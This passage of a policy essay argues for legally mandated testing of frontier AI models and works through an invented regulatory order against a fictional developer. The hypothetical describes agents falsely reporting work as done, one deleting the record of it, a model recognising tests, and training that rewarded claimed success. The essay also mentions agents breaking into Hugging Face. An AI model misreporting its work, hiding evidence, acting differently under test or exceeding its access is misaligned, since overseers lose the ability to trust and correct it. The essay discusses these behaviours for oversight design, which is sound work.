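The speed of AI development also helps the regulator. Testing an AI model doesn't require recruiting patients, which is the greatest obstacle to drug trials. Testers can run thousands of tasks in parallel, so delays are more likely to come from shortages of skilled staff and computing power or from disputes about the test plan.

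### Few developers and fewer evaluators

Few companies train frontier models, which helps a regulator. Carpenter and Ezell think approval regulation may depend partly on the industry having a manageable number of firms. They add that suppliers of computing power may be able to detect large training runs that a developer has not reported.

People who can independently check developers' work are in short supply. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector. California has only begun to build a supply of approved evaluators. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the state must publish criteria for independent verifiers by May 1, 2027,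 and complete the main work on its register of auditors by December 1.

If a legislature ordered many studies at once, developers would compete for the same few reviewers, and some would end up with unqualified ones. A regulator could begin with a handful of orders and let small groups combine their skills, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. It would also have to hire from developers and make those hires wait before reviewing their former employers. Under this approach, some models would go unexamined at first.

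### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

Comparisons of AI with medicines usually refer to FDA's power to approve products, which goes further than a duty to test. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto over what the company does next. They argue that the veto gives the tests much of their force, because the company needs good results to get its product to market. They also cite a study of new drugs approved in 2008, in which companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 postmarketing commitments five years later. This supports pairing any duty to test with a restriction on deployment, even if the state does not license models.

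The Ada Lovelace Institute is more confident about approval. It interviewed 20 experts and concluded that general-purpose models are at least as complex as the riskiest class of medical devices and may pose risks just as severe. It wants developers to prove safety before release and regulators to have strong powers to require new evidence. It acknowledges that compliance costs could favor large companies and that the FDA mostly judges products for narrow uses. *Certified Safe* (2024) also makes a case for approval, but lists groundwork that governments should seriously pursue before they require approval for frontier models.

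The AI Now Institute (2024), by contrast, thinks FDA's approach best fits specific uses of AI, because a regulator can check whether a product works safely for a stated purpose, while the underlying model may be too general to assess. In *What Does the FDA Do?*, the institute still values review before sale for putting the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Focusing on specific uses makes sense for a diagnostic tool but fits misalignment poorly, because a tendency to deceive can come from the training of the underlying model, and every product built on that model could inherit it.

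Some critics think mandatory tests are premature. Sacks said that there was very little evidence of the catastrophe that regulators feared, though he was open to seeing some. But much of that evidence would have to come from the tests, a problem that critics of TSCA would recognize. He was speaking a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The federal government has largely sided with him. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, compared the planned order on AI to FDA's system, but Görgen notes that the draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports that another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said in July that there would be no formal licensing. The first duty to test is therefore more likely to come from the states.

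Others expect developers to treat required tests as a formality. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says organizations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only because the law demands it, and assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries more about tests that companies run for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them. Both concerns are reasonable, and which matters more depends on whether a developer can predict exactly what the reviewer will check. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own measures and set up a body to supervise them, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the work.

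Carpenter and Ezell answer the objection that regulation is premature by arguing that it can start small and improve. In 1906 Congress gave the federal government power to inspect medicines and remove them from sale. It added review before sale in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a severe accident might come before regulators have learned enough. A duty to test would produce some of the knowledge they want without first requiring an agency to decide which models are safe.

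### An illustrative order

The order below is invented, as are the company, the agency and all the numbers. No American law currently allows an official to issue one like it. Larkfield, a frontier developer, uses AI agents for its own engineering and sells access to them. A state agency, the Office, sends it this order:

| Part of the order | Terms |
|---|---|
| Triggering finding | Four times in two months, agents reported work as finished that they had not done. In one case the agent also deleted the record that would have shown this. |
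| Why existing evidence is not enough | Larkfield's usual tests found nothing similar, and its own measurements suggest that the model often recognized them as tests. |
| Models covered | The current model, and any later one that Larkfield trains by largely the same methods |
| Tier 1 | Search six months of records of ordinary work for similar episodes. Repeat the tests with more realistic tasks. Find four behaviors that the reviewer has planted in copies of the model. |
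| Tier 2, only if tier 1 leaves doubt | Examine the model's internal activity during the episodes. Find out whether a stage of training encouraged them. |
| Outside reviewer | The Office assigns one and pays from a fund to which all large developers contribute. The reviewer gets the same access as Larkfield's safety staff and writes a separate opinion. |
| Reporting clock | 48 hours for an episode still under way, and 10 days for any other result that reasonably supports a conclusion of deception. The period starts when any employee able to understand the result has it. |
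| Default | From the first day of lateness, Larkfield may not add customers or give the agents new permissions. After 30 days, a person must approve every consequential action an agent takes. |

The reviewer's tests with planted behaviors make it harder for Larkfield to submit a weak study, because its staff do not know what they are looking for. Tier 1 counts as clear only if they find all four and leave no episode unexplained. The timetable runs as follows:

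- Day 0: the order takes effect, and the Office publishes its reasons.
- Day 7: the Office assigns the reviewer.
- Day 15: Larkfield submits a study plan.
- Day 22: the Office accepts or corrects the plan.
- Day 60: Larkfield submits the tier 1 report.
- Day 70: the Office closes the order or starts tier 2.
- Day 130: Larkfield submits the tier 2 report.
- Day 145: the Office makes its decision.

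#### A late study

Larkfield misses the deadline on day 60 because it has moved the engineers to its next model. The restrictions on new customers and permissions begin on day 61. The company asks for an extension, but the Office refuses because the cause was within Larkfield's control. From day 91, the agents need a person's approval for consequential actions. On day 100, Larkfield releases the new model, which it trained by the same methods, so the restrictions apply to it too.

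The report arrives on day 112. The reviewer confirms on day 115 that it is complete, and the restrictions end, having lasted 54 days. If the restrictions cost Larkfield $1 million a day in lost business, the delay has cost it $54 million, compared with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation in California today. The Office must reply within ten days of receiving the report, the same deadline as for a report submitted on time.

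If the Office had instead approved the plan ten days late, on day 32, the deadline for tier 1 would have moved to day 70 without any request from Larkfield. If the late report had shown that the agents regularly deceived staff, the Office would have had to use its separate power to act on results, because the penalty for lateness ended when the report arrived.

#### An ambiguous result

In the second case Larkfield is on time. On day 40 an employee searching the records notices that an agent claimed to have run a check it had skipped. Larkfield must report this by day 50, even though the false claim may have been a simple error.

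The tier 1 report follows on day 60. In 600 realistic test tasks, the model never misreported its work. The true rate is probably below one in 200, if the model behaves in ordinary work as it did in the tests. But the tests could easily have missed a rate of one in 1,000, which would mean ten false reports a day because the agents complete 10,000 tasks daily. The search turned up one more doubtful episode, and Larkfield's staff found only three of the four planted behaviors.

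The report does not count as clear, so the Office starts tier 2 on day 70. It also uses its power to act on results to require a person to approve the agents' consequential actions in the meantime. The second report arrives on day 130. Larkfield has found that one stage of training rewarded the model for reporting success, whether or not the work was done. The internal measurements do not distinguish the doubtful episodes from ordinary mistakes. The reviewer writes that careless training is the most likely explanation but that the evidence does not rule out deliberate deception.

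The Office has until day 145 to decide. It requires Larkfield to correct the faulty stage of training and keep the approval rule for another 90 days while the reviewer checks the records. The rule lapses on day 235 unless the Office publishes new findings, so the Office cannot prolong it by failing to act. The Office chose this order because treating doubt as a pass would teach Larkfield and its competitors that an inconclusive study is the easiest way to satisfy an order. If it treated doubt as a failure, no developer could pass, because no existing method can rule out deception.

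If the agents complete 900,000 tasks in those 90 days without a false report, the rate of false reports is probably below one in 300,000. That is much stronger evidence than the 600 tests, but it covers only false reports that the reviewer can recognize, made while a person still had to approve the agents' actions. Larkfield may have spent months under restrictions because of a harmless fault in training. The Office may also have cleared a model that will behave differently once its actions no longer need approval.
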